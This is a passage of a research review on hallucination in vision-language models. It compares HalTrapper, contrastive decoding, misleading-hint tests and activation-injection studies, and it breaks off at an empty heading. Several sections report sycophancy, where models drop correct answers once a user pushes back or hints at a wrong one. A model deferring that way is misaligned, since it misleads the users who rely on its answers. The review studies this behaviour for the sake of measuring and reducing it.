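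A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that its own method shortened the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered recall, the share of real objects that the captions mention, from 78% to 70%. With HalTrapper and greedy decoding, by contrast, LLaVA's captions stayed at about 100 words, and recall barely moved, from 80.3% to 80.1%.

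The improvement is moderate by recent standards. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's attention without provoking hallucinations. The method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an invented object from 47.9% to 24.2%.

### Newer models on AMBER

Zheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, on AMBER. They compared HalTrapper with VCD, ICD and CODE, a contrastive method that uses the model's own description of the image. The figures are the percentage of captions with at least one hallucination.

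| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | 47.9 | 50.3 | 37.5 |
| VCD | 38.1 | 53.2 | 32.5 |
| ICD | 37.3 | 74.9 | 36.3 |
| CODE | 39.5 | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| HalTrapper | 36.3 | 46.1 | 32.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5, HalTrapper achieved an improvement of 11.6 points, and ICD achieved 10.6 without a list of suspected objects. On Janus-Pro, VCD did slightly better than HalTrapper. These results give little reason to think that the list caused HalTrapper's improvement.

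Qwen2-VL is the exception, since HalTrapper improved its captions and the other three methods made them worse. (ICD's 74.9 may be a misprint, because the paper gives the same number for the share of real objects that ICD's captions covered.) HalTrapper's captions covered slightly fewer real objects than ordinary captions on Qwen2-VL (70.9% against 71.8%) and slightly more on Janus-Pro (66.5% against 65.6%).

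### Does the case against contrastive decoding apply?

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that contrastive decoding improves benchmark scores for two reasons unrelated to hallucination.

VCD can raise accuracy by shifting the model toward answering "yes". On POPE's random questions about COCO images, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so this brought the model closer to the correct share, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD made it say "yes" even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. On some sets, adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt improved accuracy as much as a contrastive method did.

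This objection doesn't apply to HalTrapper, which Zheng and colleagues tested on captions. Even for POPE, they had the model write a caption and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the caption mentioned the object in question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points in all nine versions of the test.

The other reason is the plausibility constraint. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 is asked about an absent cell phone and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With a 10% constraint, a word needs at least a tenth of the top word's probability, which here is 9.1%. This rules out "yes", so the model always answers correctly. The constraint makes sampling behave like greedy decoding, which would have given the right answer anyway.

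This does matter for captions. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images:

| Decoding | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD | 57.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% |
| SID | 51.8% |
| Greedy | 50.0% |

Replacing VCD's correction with random noise of similar size lowered the share to 51.4%, so the noise did better than the correction. Yin and colleagues had already found that VCD and SID increased the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to about 25% under greedy decoding.

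Neither study tested HalTrapper, but both help interpret its results. HalTrapper applies the constraint and ordinary sampling does not, so part of its 10-point gain under sampling probably comes from the constraint. In the test by Bendre and colleagues, the constraint alone added four points. The AMBER results have the same weakness, because Zheng and colleagues also used sampling for them. That may be why all four contrastive methods helped LLaVA about equally.

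The constraint cannot explain the gain under greedy decoding, because the most likely word always passes it and adding the constraint alone would not change the caption. In this setting, LLaVA's share of hallucinated captions fell from 52.2% to only 51.4% with ICD and 50.0% with CODE, but to 41.6% with HalTrapper. Inserting the list evidently has an effect that the other methods lack.

The difference also has a plausible explanation. Bendre and colleagues found that VCD's and SID's degraded inputs still carried much of the information about which objects were present, and ICD's carried nearly all of it. They argue that this information largely cancels in the subtraction. HalTrapper uses the intact image in both runs, so visual information should mostly cancel there too, but the effect of a list of named objects remains. If the list is good, the correction has a specific target. Measuring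 whether the correction lowers the scores of invented objects more than those of real ones would test this directly.

### What is on the list?

The list has a fixed length of ten objects for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 and five for the other models. If the detectors flag too many, HalTrapper drops some, giving priority to those from Internal Grounding. If they flag too few, it fills the remaining places with random objects.

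For LLaVA, random objects may often outnumber the flagged ones. In three of the printed examples, the detectors flagged one to three objects, and random objects filled the other seven to nine places. For an image of a teddy bear on a camera, the detectors flagged only a cell phone. The original caption also mentioned a person, and the new one did not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that suppressing "cell phone" also suppressed "person" because the two are related. The nine random objects could also have contributed, and so could any small change in the scores, since one different word early in a caption alters everything after it.

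They report no test with a list of random objects alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the detectors. A random list might help if it made the second run more likely to add objects in general, because the subtraction would then discourage all additions. Caption length and recall stayed steady, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind but not against a mild one that mostly affects uncertain objects.

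The control would have to follow HalTrapper's own padding rule, which excludes any object mentioned in the first caption or the imagined scenes. The padding therefore depends partly on the image, because the rule excludes every real object in the first caption. A list drawn without this rule would be more likely to suppress correct words.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time, gives some indirect evidence. It used LLaVA-1.5 with sampling:

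| Source of the flagged objects | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 58.6% | 18.8% |
| External Expansion | 51.0% | 14.4% |
| Internal Grounding | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| Both | 48.6% | 14.5% |

External Expansion alone lowered the share of hallucinated captions by 7.6 points and Internal Grounding alone by 8.2. Using both lowered it by 10.0 points, less than the 15.8 expected if the gains added up. The two lists may prevent many of the same errors, for instance because removing one invented object also prevents later ones, as Peng and colleagues found. Or much of the gain may come from the constraint and the padding, which both tests share. If each detector's own contribution were independent of the other's, this shared part would account for 5.8 of the 10 points.

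The two detectors also test different things. Internal Grounding flags objects from the ordinary caption, so its result shows that the model can drop some errors once they are flagged. This could happen even if the provoked and ordinary errors were different. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gets a similar list without provocation, by checking the objects in a draft caption with a separate object detector. External Expansion lists objects that the model imagined, so its 7.6 points are more direct evidence about transfer. They are also harder to interpret, because none of the imagined objects in the printed examples had appeared in the original caption.

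### From a car to a carousel

CHAIR recognizes only 80 kinds of object, so a caption's score can improve when an invented object that CHAIR counts is replaced by one that it doesn't. This may have happened in one of Zheng and colleagues' examples. LLaVA's original caption for a photograph of a girl with a kite mentions an invented car in the background. After suppression, the caption mentions "a carousel visible in the background" instead. COCO has a label for cars but none for carousels, so CHAIR counts one error in the first caption and none in the second, whether or not the photograph shows a carousel.

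HalTrapper's improvement on AMBER, which covers more kinds of object, suggests that such substitutions are not the whole explanation. OpenCHAIR would be a stricter test. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, it replaces CHAIR's fixed word lists with a language model's judgment. *AdaIAT* (2026) used it to test another method on 2,000 images, but Zheng and colleagues report no OpenCHAIR result for HalTrapper.

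The per-caption score can also miss improvements because it ignores how many invented objects a caption contains, as *THRONE* (2024) points out. But for LLaVA with greedy decoding, both CHAIR scores fell by about a fifth, so there is no sign that the per-caption score missed a large improvement.

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o look at 50 images and grade their captions from 1 to 10, considering errors such as wrong colors and numbers. The average accuracy score rose from 6.06 to 6.12, which is equivalent to three of the 50 captions each gaining one point. The average detail score rose from 6.18 to 6.38. Fifty images are too few to establish such small differences, so this test neither confirms nor refutes the larger improvement on CHAIR.

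### Training on self-made hallucinations

A model can also learn from errors that it makes on purpose. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, call their method APASI. It works as follows:

1. The model captions an image.
2. The software picks about a fifth of the sentences, favoring later ones.
3. For each, it selects an object that the caption doesn't mention but that often appears with the caption's other objects in the model's own descriptions.
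4. Without access to the image, the model writes a sentence about that object, which replaces the original one.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the original caption to the altered one.

Training on about 23,000 such pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 51.0% to 38.1%. Lu and colleagues also ran the control that HalTrapper lacks, using random absent objects instead of associated ones. The share then fell to 44.4%, so about half of the improvement came from training against invented sentences of any kind, and the rest from the choice of object. When the model received no object to write about, the share rose to 66.7%, because the sentences it was trained against were often true.

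The proportion may differ for HalTrapper, which changes the scores for one caption rather than the model. But it shows how much a random list might achieve, and why fewer hallucinations alone would not prove that the provoked objects were the right ones. In APASI, the model writes the false sentences without the image, so they can reflect only the caption and the model's habits. Training on them still reduces the model's ordinary errors.

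## What does it show when a misleading hint changes an answer?

HalTrapper compares a list of provoked objects with the objects in a caption. A question such as "Is the bus blue?" has one short answer, so there is no list to compare. Other methods ask the model the question twice, once normally and once with a hint that points to a different answer. If the answer changes, these methods treat the original answer as weakly supported.

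### Asking twice

In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked models multiple-choice and true/false questions about images. They recorded each model's ordinary answer, then repeated the question, adding "The true answer is" followed by a wrong option. Like a false premise or a forceful tone, the hint adds text that competes with the image. Dang and colleagues expect a model to keep its answer if its knowledge is well established.

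Their measure is the misleading rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i \text{ correct})\;\mathbb{1}(a'_i \text{ wrong})}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i \text{ correct})}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ordinary answer to question *i* and $a'_i$ is the answer with the hint. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the hint makes 52 of those 80 answers wrong, the misleading rate is 65%. Twelve open models also averaged 65% across nine datasets, and individual models ranged from 46% to 92%. When the ordinary answer was wrong and the hint named the correct option, 83% of the answers became correct.

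The researchers also had GPT-4o write implicit hints, which suggest a wrong answer without stating it. For a picture of a blue bus, one such hint was that blue buses are rare in urban areas. The success rate of implicit hints depends heavily on how many are tried per question. On the questions where models were hardest to mislead, the rate was about 55% with one implicit hint per question and about 78% with five, apparently because a question counted as a success if any of the five worked.

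Dang and colleagues built the Multimodal Uncertainty Benchmark, which contains about 2,500 questions, from six of the datasets. They kept only questions on which explicit hints had changed the answers of six, nine or all twelve models. On this benchmark, the average misleading rate of 17 models was 67% for explicit hints and 81% for implicit ones. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary questions, because every question in the benchmark had already misled at least half of the twelve models.

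A hint that misleads a model once does not always mislead it again, either. In a retest on the questions that had misled all twelve models, the average misleading rate was about 91%, and GLM4V-9B's was only 65%.

### The link with inconsistency

Dang and colleagues asked the same question 20 times, and this repetition provides their main evidence that a changed answer reveals something about the original one. The consistency rate is the share of runs that give the most common answer, so a model that answers "B" in 13 of 20 runs has a rate of 65%.

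They tested about 700 benchmark questions this way and report "a clear negative correlation" between the misleading rate and consistency, but give no coefficient. In a separate comparison of four models, average consistency was 83% on questions that had misled few models and 65% on questions that had misled many. All four models were less consistent on the second group, by 12 to 26 points.

This links induced behavior to ordinary behavior, but it is weaker evidence for transfer than it looks, because the comparison groups questions by how many models they misled. It shows that some questions produce unstable answers across models, but not whether a particular model's changed answer predicts that model's own inconsistency.

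A model can also be inconsistent without being wrong. The twelve open models correctly answered 75% of the questions on which six models had been misled, 55% of those on which nine had, and 58% of those on which all twelve had. The average misleading rate for explicit hints rose from 69% to 87% between the last two groups, but accuracy did not fall.

Some answers would change without any hint. If a model samples its answers and gives the right one 65% of the time, a correct first answer is followed by a wrong second one 35% of the time. Dang and colleagues found that adding a simulated typo of one character or word to the question turned 62% of correct answers wrong. The misleading rate does not subtract such changes, so it cannot separate the effect of a false hint from the effect of asking again.

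### Right or wrong, changed or stable

Calculating a misleading rate requires knowing which answers were correct. A user who doesn't know that sees only whether the answer changed. The table sorts answers from two experiments into the four possible cases:

| Ordinary answer | After the hint | SEED-Bench, per 1,000 answers | Left/right questions, 96 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stable | 321 | 62 |
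| Right | Changed | 344 | 16 |
| Wrong | Changed | 263 | 2 |
| Wrong | Stable | 72 | 16 |

The SEED-Bench column follows from averages that Dang and colleagues published for a collection of multiple-choice questions. The models answered 66% of the questions correctly, and hints changed 52% of the right answers and corrected 78% of the wrong ones. (A few wrong answers in the last row may have changed to another wrong option.)

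A changed answer is a weak warning here. Of the 607 answers that changed, 263 (43%) were wrong, compared with 34% of all answers. More than half of the warnings would be false alarms. Stable answers are more informative, since only 18% of them were wrong.

For a warning that is either on or off, AUROC depends only on how often wrong and right answers change:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_{\text{wrong}} - c_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

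On SEED-Bench this gives 63%. With the averages for all nine datasets (83% and 65%), it gives 59%. The result for individual models ranges from 49% for Qwen-VL-Chat, which is no better than chance, to 68% for GLM4V-9B.

Even these figures may be too favorable. When the ordinary answer was wrong, the researchers' hint named the correct option, which the image may support. A user without the answer key would often suggest another wrong option. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because they have only one alternative answer. On MME, a collection of such questions, hints changed 69% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 58%.

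### A direct test on images

The last column of the table comes from *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether changed answers reveal errors in the original ones. It used 48 pairs of photographs, each with a claim, such as "the cup is left of the bowl", that was true of one photograph and false of the other. The hint listed the two objects and the relation in labeled fields but swapped the objects, so it described the bowl as left of the cup. The instructions told the model to answer the question even if the hint was inaccurate.

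Each model answered the question once without a hint and three times with the swapped hint, with the fields in a different order each time. The answer without a hint got a higher suspicion score for each of the three hinted answers that disagreed with it. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the score from three harmless variations, which changed the wording of the question or the labels of the answer options.

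| Model | AUROC with swapped hints | AUROC with harmless variations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 63% |
| Qwen2-VL | 68% | 78% |
| LLaVA | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 52% |

A sixth model, from NVIDIA, reached 91% with swapped hints, but 61 of its 96 original answers were not in a valid format, so its score mostly reflects formatting failures.

Swapped hints did better than harmless variations by two to five points on three models and worse by ten or more on the other two. With 96 answers per model, the small gains could easily be due to chance. There is little reason to use misleading hints if rewording the question works about as well.

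Qwen3-VL's results, in the table of four cases, show the main weakness. The model gave 18 wrong answers, and 16 of them stayed the same under all three hints. Of the 18 answers that changed, 16 had been right. A user who trusted the stable answers and doubted the changed ones would have missed nearly every error.

Such stable errors are a general problem for methods that rely on disagreement between answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which repeated sampling produces the same short wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, is then zero, so the wrong answer appears certain.

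### Deference to the user

A model can change a correct answer because it defers to the user, even when the image supports that answer well. This is called sycophancy, which *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) defines as abandoning a correct output for one the user seems to prefer. Earlier work cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that asking only "are you sure?", which contains no false information, changed 46% of answers on average across ten models.

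A distinction from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps to separate deference from weak support. The gap is the lead of the correct answer over the wrong one that the hint names. The push can be understood as the amount by which the hint favors the wrong answer. The answer flips when the push is larger than the gap:

| Gap | Push | Result | Likely reason |
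|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Flips | Weak support |
| 3 | 4 | Flips | Strong deference |
| 3 | 2 | Stable | Support outweighs the hint |

How hard a hint pushes varies between models, wordings and topics, so a single flip does not show whether the gap was small or the push was large. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) uses a measure much like the misleading rate. It counts switches from a correct answer to a suggested wrong option, and cautions that the count does not measure confidence or prove that the original answer reflected stable knowledge.

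A hint can also shift a model toward a particular word. In a related experiment by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-VL judged 96 pairs of opposite claims about an image, such as "the cup is left of the bowl" and "the bowl is left of the cup". It said "no" to both claims in 19 pairs without a hint and in 49 pairs with swapped hints. A general shift toward "no" changes correct "yes" answers and leaves wrong "no" answers as they were, so treating a changed answer as a warning would flag those correct answers and miss those wrong ones.

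*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that persuasive false text was most effective on questions that require knowledge or reasoning. Questions about recognizing objects were among the most resistant, though the text still misled models on many of them. A misleading rate averaged over all question types may therefore be a poor guide to object hallucinations.

### What newer models do under pressure

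Newer models still follow hints. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints led twelve text-only reasoning models to change their answers to the suggested option in 20% to 45% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable with the 65% from Dang and colleagues, because they include answers that were already wrong and come from tests with other kinds of hint.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. The study covered eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using only text. Each test included a question, the model's own answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. The control was identical except that it left out the pushback. Subtracting the rate of changed answers in the control removes the changes that come only from asking again, which the misleading rate includes.

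On moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's earlier answers were divided than when they all agreed. This supports Dang and colleagues' idea that pressure reveals which answers are unsettled. But all 21 earlier answers agreed on most questions, and those questions still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. So when one of those models changes its answer, it may be on a question where the model had seemed certain.

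Huang and Zhang did not treat the consensus labels on the moral questions as the truth, so those results cannot show whether an answer was right before it changed. They also used arithmetic problems with known answers, where whether a change suggested an error in the original answer depended on the model. When given the same kind of opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Using a change as a sign that the original answer was wrong would therefore give an AUROC of about 76%, far higher than for any model in Dang and colleagues' test. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 42%, worse than chance.

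The difference seems to come from what the models did before they answered again. Sonnet usually redid the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical work in the control, compared with 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and most of the recalculated answers were right. Haiku often changed its answer without showing any work. For a vision-language model, recalculating would mean examining the image again, but neither Dang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested whether the models did this.

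One alternative is to ignore the new answer and measure the model's confidence after the hint. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversations, suggests that this would not help much. A probe separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 85% before a user tried to persuade the model, but only 65% afterward, because it then tracked the answer the model kept rather than the truth.

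### Does training repair the answers or remove the signal?

Dang and colleagues also trained the twelve open models to resist hints, using 1,000 examples with explicit hints and 1,000 with implicit ones. On their benchmark, the misleading rate fell to 6.97% for explicit hints and 32.77% for implicit ones. Accuracy rose by about five points on the benchmark, but by less than two points on MMStar and AI2D, two other collections.

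If weak support had caused the original changes, and training had strengthened that support, accuracy should have improved substantially. The results on SEED-Bench, which did not supply any of the training examples for this test, suggest that the models mainly learned to ignore hints:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 66% | 73% |
| Right answers changed by a hint | 52% | 7% |
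| Wrong answers corrected by a hint | 78% | 17% |
| AUROC of a changed answer as a warning | 63% | 55% |

Training reduced the number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions from 336 to 270. But hints had changed 263 of the 336 wrong answers before training, and they changed only about 47 of the 270 afterward. A user who relies on changed answers as a warning would therefore miss about 223 errors after training, up from 73 before.

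Repeated questioning probably became less useful too. On questions that had misled many models, the consistency of the four models tested rose from 65% to 91%. Their accuracy on the questions that had misled all twelve models rose from about 54% to 62%. Because consistency rose much more than accuracy, more of the remaining errors must now recur in every run.

In models trained only on explicit hints, implicit hints still turned between 58% and 69% of correct answers wrong, depending on the group of questions. If training had made the answers themselves more secure, it should have protected them against both kinds of hint. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) found similarly uneven results for text-only models. Its training reduced deference to answers suggested in the prompt by 15 to 17 percentage points, but reduced giving in to follow-up challenges by at most four points.

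Confidence scores may preserve some of the lost signal. Expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.47 to 0.23 after Dang and colleagues' training. However, they measured it in the setting where hints are meant to turn correct answers wrong, so some of the improvement may come from following fewer false hints.

A model that ignores false hints is more useful than one that follows them, so none of this is an argument against the training. But a low misleading rate is not evidence that a model's ordinary answers are right, and a detector based on hints would need new tests after every round of this training.

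### Removing a word instead of adding a hint

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes parts of the question instead of adding false information, so the prompt contains no opinion for the model to defer to. The method works on text alone and predicts whether the model's original answer was correct.

One of the researchers' examples asks which musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Both recorded for the label, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton, and that this association outweighs the rest of the question.

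The detector measures how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer $y_c$ to the alternative $y_a$:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability of an answer to question *x*, adjusted for the answer's length. It then works as follows:

1. It neutralizes each keyword in turn and records how much the preference changes.
2. It removes an influential keyword from the question.
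3. It repeats the measurements on the remaining keywords.
4. A trained classifier uses both sets of measurements to predict whether the original answer was correct.

If "Warner Bros. Records" misled the model, removing it should lead the model to choose Stewart. But if the model had correctly chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars, it should become undecided when that name is removed. It is essential to look at what happens after the removal, because sensitivity to a keyword reveals little by itself. On questions about scientists, neutralizing a keyword shifted the preference by an average of 0.50 for correct answers and 0.45 for wrong ones. Correct answers can depend on a single word as much as wrong ones do, just as they can change after a hint.

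With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector had an AUROC of 91% on questions about scientists for which a separate test had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. It reached 79% on the full set of scientist questions and 75% on mathematical word problems. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, reached only 58% on the full set of scientist questions but did better than the detector on the word problems, at 79%. A classifier trained only on the scientist questions had an AUROC of 93% on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

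These results show that changing a question on purpose can reveal whether the original answer was right, at least in text, but they do not fully confirm the explanation. Tong and colleagues expect the method to work best when a distracting association causes the error, and less well when the model has learned something false. Yet the method's highest AUROC, 95%, was on trivia questions, where Tong and colleagues attributed only 11% of errors to distraction and 48% to false knowledge. The classifier may therefore use other differences between right and wrong answers.

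Unlike a hint, the method also requires a rival answer, access to the model's internal calculations and a classifier trained on labeled examples. Tong and colleagues did not test images, but a comparable test for a vision-language model might mask the part of the image that most influences the answer and check whether the model recovers or becomes undecided.

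## Do induced hallucinations resemble those that arise on their own?

A warning based on provoked errors depends on transfer from induced to spontaneous hallucinations. "Transfer" can stand for three different claims:

- The two kinds of error look alike.
- They have the same cause inside the model.
- A detector built on one kind works on the other.

A user who relies on warnings needs only the claim about detectors to be true, but that claim doesn't follow from the other two. A model may write "bowl" because it misclassified a round patch or because bowls are common in kitchen scenes. The error looks the same either way, but a detector that responds to diffuse attention might catch it in only one of these cases. Conversely, a detector might work on both induced and spontaneous errors because both tend to come late in the text.

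Most of the available studies also use errors that people wrote, that another model inserted into correct text, or that researchers produced by altering the model's internal state. None of these errors came from giving a model misleading context.

### Do the errors look alike?

Mickus and colleagues asked people to invent hallucinations because they wanted a test for hallucination detectors that would not go out of date along with the models that supplied its examples. Their dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of them. The researchers picked half of these at random and used Gemma3-27B to help pick the other half, to get a better balance of error types. For the remaining 1,600, writers in each language invented faulty answers to 100 questions, and the researchers translated these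 into the other three languages and corrected the translations. Three annotators marked the false passages in every answer.

The human-written answers have a recognizable style, but so do those of some models. A simple classifier that used only sequences of letters and words identified the source of English answers with an F1 of 88% for human-written answers, 88% for Qwen3-VL, 86% for Gemma3 and 43% for InternVL3. Because this test covers the whole answer, it shows little about the errors themselves.

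The induced errors differ in frequency from natural ones by design. The writers put one type of error in each answer and aimed for an even mix of types. Most randomly chosen model answers contain no error, and models rarely misread text or miscount in this collection.

The invented errors also seem easier to judge. The annotators agreed with each other more often on the human-written answers than on the models'. When Gemma3-27B classified each answer by error type, or as having no error, its label matched at least one annotator's on 66% of the human-written answers. For the five models' answers, the figure was between 46% and 57%.

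The main argument for using invented errors is that detectors rank in much the same order on them as on models' own errors. Mickus and colleagues used ten vision-language models as detectors and calculated an F1 score for each detector in each language, which gave 40 scores per source of answers. The scores on human-written answers correlated with those on the models' answers at between 0.71 (Qwen3-VL) and 0.92 (LLaVA-NeXT). Correlations between the scores on different models' answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. They call human-written errors a viable substitute for model errors in benchmarks, but caution that they tested few detection methods.

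MiniCPM's answers were a slightly better substitute for Qwen3-VL's answers (a correlation of 0.77) than the human-written ones were (0.71). Scores can also correlate highly when the errors are different, because a large model will usually be a better detector than a small one on any material.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing transfer. It used a detector based on LLaVA-NeXT's internal signals, which had an F1 of only about 20% on both human-written and model-written answers. The researchers chose a new threshold on one source of answers and applied it to the others. A threshold chosen on human-written answers raised the F1 on the models' answers by four to seven points, about as much as one chosen on Gemma3's answers. A threshold chosen on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered it slightly. Invented errors can evidently help to set a threshold, but this detector remained weak,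 and setting a threshold is a much smaller task than learning to recognize hallucinations.

SHEEP is also limited as evidence about spontaneous errors because many of the models' errors were answers to questions designed to cause them. The questions come from HaloQuest, which includes many false premises, and VISaGE, which asks about unusual objects such as three-legged cats. The comparison is therefore largely between errors that people invented and errors that difficult questions provoked, with few ordinary captions on either side.

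### Inserted errors and a model's own

*HalLoc* uses GPT-4 to insert errors into correct text about an image. Each error starts as a wrong answer to a question about that image. Some wrong answers borrow a property from another object in the picture, so that a wooden shelf beside a glass window becomes a glass shelf. Others use objects or properties that often appear together. About 40% come directly from wrong options in an existing dataset or from actual mistakes by LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. GPT-4 finds a suitable place in the text for the wrong answer, inserts it and checks the result.

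Six human judges examined samples from the dataset and found that 91% of the inserted errors were actually false and 98% fitted their context. They were not asked whether a model would have made the same errors. The mix of errors also depends partly on what GPT-4 can insert. In captions, it succeeded in inserting 57% of object errors but only 30% of relation errors, so relation errors are scarcer in the captions than in the shorter texts.

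Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, warn that inserted errors may be distributed differently from models' own mistakes. They therefore collected 91,869 unedited answers from six vision-language models. Two other models marked the hallucinated words, and people reviewed the answers on which the two disagreed. The warning is plausible, but the experiments compare detectors with each other and don't measure how inserted errors differ from those in unedited answers.

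Such a measurement would also need ordinary inputs. More than half of the answers in HalluWord's training and validation data respond to questions from HaloQuest. About 49% of those answers contain a hallucination, compared with 31% of the answers to questions from A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about images. An error in an unedited answer is the model's own, but it isn't spontaneous if the question contained a false premise.

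### Adding an object to the model's internal state

A false word in a caption can have more than one cause. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, demonstrated this by creating the cause themselves. As a vision-language model processes its input, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for an image of an object, such as a pizza, and subtracted the average for images of many objects. The difference is a direction $\hat v$ that stands for "pizza". They then added it to the activation *h* of chosen tokens:

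$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat v$$

With α = 0.2, the added part is a fifth as long as the original activation.

They applied this to Gemma-3-27B and 108 COCO photographs that did not contain the object. No caption mentioned the object without the added direction, but 87% did after they added it to the visual tokens in layer 21. They also tried a direction derived from text, added while the model wrote its answer. With this direction, 5% of the captions mentioned the object at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4.

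The two interventions can produce the same false word, but the model reports them differently. In a separate test, the researchers showed the model a plain gray image and told it that they might have injected a "thought" separate from the image. The model had to name what it saw and state whether there was an injected thought.

| Where the researchers added the object | Captions that mention it | Reported as seen | Injection reported |
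|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens, α = 0.2 | 87% | 47% | 0% |
| Answer, α = 0.2 | 5% | 23% | 45% |
| Answer, α = 0.4 | 42% | 51% | – |

A detector that relied on the model's own reports would catch some of the objects added during the answer but none of those added to the visual tokens. Likewise, a model could put the same wrong word in a caption because of a leading phrase or because it misperceived the image, and the two errors could leave different traces inside the model.

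When the researchers asked whether the object was in the photograph, the intervention raised the share of "yes" answers from 7% to between 12% and 19%. Adding an unrelated object or a random direction had a similar effect, so the increase was not specific to the object. In captions, however, random directions never made the object appear. An error provoked in one type of answer may therefore not appear in another. Under the same intervention, a model can describe a pizza in a caption but usually deny that there is one when asked.

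The experiment shows a possible cause of hallucinations but doesn't measure how often that cause produces them. Changing activations is an artificial intervention, and the detailed results come from one model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether hallucinations arise in the same way without an intervention.

### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Text-only models provide more evidence that similar errors can have different causes. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated questions a model could not answer from those it could answer but sometimes got wrong. They asked three models each factual question six times. If a model was never right, they counted it as not knowing the answer. If it was right every time, they asked again with a changed prompt and looked for new errors.

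Four kinds of prompt applied different amounts of pressure. The mildest only asked for factual and precise answers. Another asked the question in the voice of an invented persona. A third told a story, with typos, about a student named Bob who only needs to pass a hard test. The strongest placed three wrong answers to other questions before the real question. Of the questions the models had previously answered correctly every time, they got 4% to 12% wrong under the mildest prompt and 11% to 24% wrong under the strongest.

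The mildest prompt only asks for accuracy, which many users do and which is hardly an attempt to mislead. The errors that occur under it therefore make the distinction between induced and spontaneous hallucinations less clear. Some errors that seem to result from pressure may just reflect how a model's answers vary with wording.

Errors despite knowledge were also easier to correct. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of them, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions that the models had never answered correctly.

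A probe of the model's internal state could partly distinguish between correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy was 60% to 70% when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% for the milder prompts, compared with 33% by chance.

A model can misdescribe an image because it cannot make out an object, which is the nearest equivalent of ignorance. It can also misdescribe an object it would otherwise recognize because the prompt suggests something else, which is the equivalent of an error despite knowledge. Misleading context mainly produces this second kind of error. Ordinary captions probably contain both kinds, so a detector built on provoked errors could work well on errors caused by context and miss those caused by poor perception.

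### Training a detector on artificial errors

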